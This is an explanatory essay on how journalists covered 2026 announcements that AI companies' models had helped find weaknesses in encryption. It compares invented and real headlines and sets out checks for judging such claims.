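Martineau suggested that style guides forbid reporters from describing chatbots as if they were people. This may make articles more precise, but Hou and colleagues found that describing chatbots this way had almost no effect on what readers believed about AI. Rules that define what AI is can also become outdated. In the same 2023 article, the communication researcher Nick Diakopoulos explained that a language model is "literally just walking down the line statistically", adding one word after another. A newsroom that had made this its standard explanation would have struggled to report the Riemann proof. A rule that reporters must say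 who checked a claim would have worked equally well in 2023 and in the year of the proof.

### Two discoveries in one week

Late in 2026 reporters had to cover an important AI story whose central facts were secret. Much internet encryption depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and hard to solve. RSA, for example, relies on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product, which in RSA-2048 is about 617 digits long. Although none exists yet, a large enough quantum computer could recover the primes, so the US standards agency, NIST, has approved post-quantum standards, which run on ordinary computers and rely on different problems.

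In November, rumours spread that an AI company had broken RSA. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* reports that vague posts by company employees encouraged them, and Scott Aaronson wrote that he had heard "many, many rumors" of a fast way to factor large numbers. The four papers Anthropic published on 30 November were instead about the lattice problems behind the new post-quantum standards. One described a way for a future quantum computer to attack two of those standards. A panel of outside cryptographers had seen the results in advance and called the attack "galactic", meaning faster in theory but requiring far too much computation to be practical. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) explains that it would take far more than 2^1000 operations.

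The story seemed to be over. In *Anthropic Papers Dispel Apocalyptic Cryptography Rumors*, Pearl (2026) adopted the word "nothingburger" for the on-page headline and wrote that "we now know where the rumors were coming from". On 1 December the security writer Paul Walsh went further in *Anthropic’s AI encryption scare was a PR stunt. It didn’t break anything* (2026). Both were right that the lattice papers did not threaten anyone's bank account.

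The next day the National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", and told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in a briefing that this discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice papers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Some of the rumours may have concerned this second discovery, so Pearl's explanation of them was premature.

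On 5 December the companies confirmed that it was theirs. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), they said that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". They did not say which algorithms were affected or how they had found the flaws.

### Four ways to open the story

A writer could have opened an article about the statement in several ways. These four openings are invented illustrations.

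- Dismissive (illustration): Two AI companies say their secret models have found secret flaws in algorithms they refuse to name. By their own account, the public is in no immediate danger. It is the second encryption scare in a week to come to nothing.
- Promotional (illustration): AI has found what generations of cryptographers missed. Unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI have uncovered flaws in the mathematics of internet security, and the two companies are already leading the move to stronger protection.
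- Alarmed (illustration): The locks on your bank account, your medical records and your private messages may be about to fail. AI has found flaws in the mathematics behind them, and the NSA has told America's most sensitive networks to hurry to replace their encryption.
- Realist (illustration): Anthropic and OpenAI say that tests of unreleased AI models have exposed weaknesses in some of the cryptography now protecting the internet, and a British security agency calls the discovery valid. Nobody has named the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell how serious the weaknesses are. The companies and the British agency see no immediate threat to the public, and the *Financial Times* reports that the research did not break RSA-2048, which protects online finance.

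| Fact | Dismissive | Promotional | Alarmed | Realist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The companies named no algorithms | Included | Omitted | Omitted | Included |
| A British agency confirmed the discovery as valid | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Included |
| The companies saw no immediate threat to the public | Included | Omitted | Omitted | Included |
| The research reportedly did not break RSA-2048 | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Included |
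| The NSA urged sensitive networks to move faster | Omitted | Omitted | Included | Omitted |

The realist opening leaves out the NSA's warning. A good editor would ask for it in the next sentence, because it is the best reason for a reader to take the story seriously. The dismissive opening contains two of the five facts and misleads mainly through its last four words, which shows that a writer can produce dismissive coverage almost entirely from accurate statements.

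Real headlines covered a similar range. Walsh's headline is as dismissive as the invented opening, but he wrote it about the lattice papers before the NSA's warning. An alarmed one is Taylor (2026), *The scariest AI news yet just broke*, which Miles Taylor, a former chief of staff at the Department of Homeland Security, published as a newsletter post marked "Paid". He mentioned that federal agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. But "reading between the lines", he concluded that someone had discovered how to break standard encryption and that few organisations yet had enough computing power to use the method.

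No public information supported that conclusion. On the same day, the cryptographer Eamonn Postlethwaite gave three possible explanations in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*: a new attack for ordinary computers, a more efficient one for quantum computers, or better quantum error correction. He said no published information made any of them more or less plausible, and a reporter with no knowledge of cryptography could have quoted him.

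The promotional tone was easier to find in October, when TechRadar's *'What AI mostly brings is persistence'*, an article about earlier results, credited the two companies' AIs with cracking ciphers "in record time".

Mainstream headlines on 5 December were mostly restrained, but small differences in wording mattered. *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, limited the finding in its headline to "some ways data is protected". *OpenAI and Anthropic confirm their models found weaknesses in the internet's encryption* (MacDonald, 2026) left out the "some". Both headlines credited the models with the discovery, whereas the companies had said researchers found the weaknesses while testing models. As with Anthropic's enzyme system, readers could not tell how much of the work people had done.

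The Associated Press story also turned the companies' assurance that these findings posed no immediate threat into the much broader claim that "current AI models" posed none. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, avoided this in the headline by attributing the assurance to the companies. Johnson also distinguished between the two discoveries and said that nobody had specified whether the second only weakened the affected standards or broke them completely.

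### What a writer can check

The announcement gave too little information to judge how serious the finding was, because "weakness" can describe a change of almost any size. Suppose an attack used to need 2^128 operations and now needs 2^120. That is 1/256 as much work, but a machine that performs a billion billion operations a second would still take about 42 billion years. If the attack needed only 2^60 operations, the same machine would finish in about a second. A reporter should also ask how many algorithms the models had tried to attack, and how much of the internet uses the affected ones. Whitehouse offered a partial answer when he said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, but that doesn't necessarily cover the digital signatures that prove a website is genuine.

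Everyone who commented had an interest. A company that finds flaws in internet security looks powerful, and Johnson notes that the two companies used their statement to argue against restrictions on cryptographic research by American AI companies. The NCSC wanted organisations to meet its upgrade deadlines, and Whitehouse used the news to tell them that "these aren't optional". Such interests are a reason to prefer details a source would rather not give, and to notice when sources with different interests agree.

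The model's date matters because readers will assume that a story about AI applies to the chatbot they use. These models were unreleased, and the companies said only that the discoveries were made "in recent months". A writer could therefore report that some AI systems had helped find the flaws, but not that the public could use ChatGPT or Claude to do the same.

There was more independent confirmation than the dismissive opening implies, but it was weaker than the term suggests. The NCSC doesn't sell AI and called the discovery valid, but it had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse did not describe any checks by the NCSC itself. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) attributes the report about RSA-2048 to two unnamed people who spoke to the *Financial Times*. The report was also narrower than it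 sounded, because the research could have weakened RSA-2048 without breaking it, and Bitcoin, whose price fell sharply, relies on elliptic-curve signatures instead of RSA.

A writer should also say what would change the verdict, which requires understanding why the official advice was so urgent. Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, suggested that the NSA disagreed with the rest of the government about whether the threat was immediate. But the NSA had signed the reassuring statement as well as issuing the urgent advice, and the two are compatible. Spies can collect encrypted messages now and read them when they have a way to break the encryption. A rule of thumb from the mathematician Michele Mosca shows when this matters:

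years the data must stay secret + years needed to switch > years until someone can break the encryption

Suppose a practical attack is 20 years away and switching takes four years. Intelligence files that must stay secret for 25 years are already at risk, because 25 plus four is more than 20, but a bank card that expires in three years is not, because three plus four is less than 20.

The alarmed opening would look much closer to the truth if the NCSC brought forward its deadline for the most important systems, which is still the end of 2030, or if banks began replacing their encryption within weeks. The same would be true of the dismissive opening if the companies let the panel that reviewed the lattice papers examine these findings too, and the panel called them "galactic".
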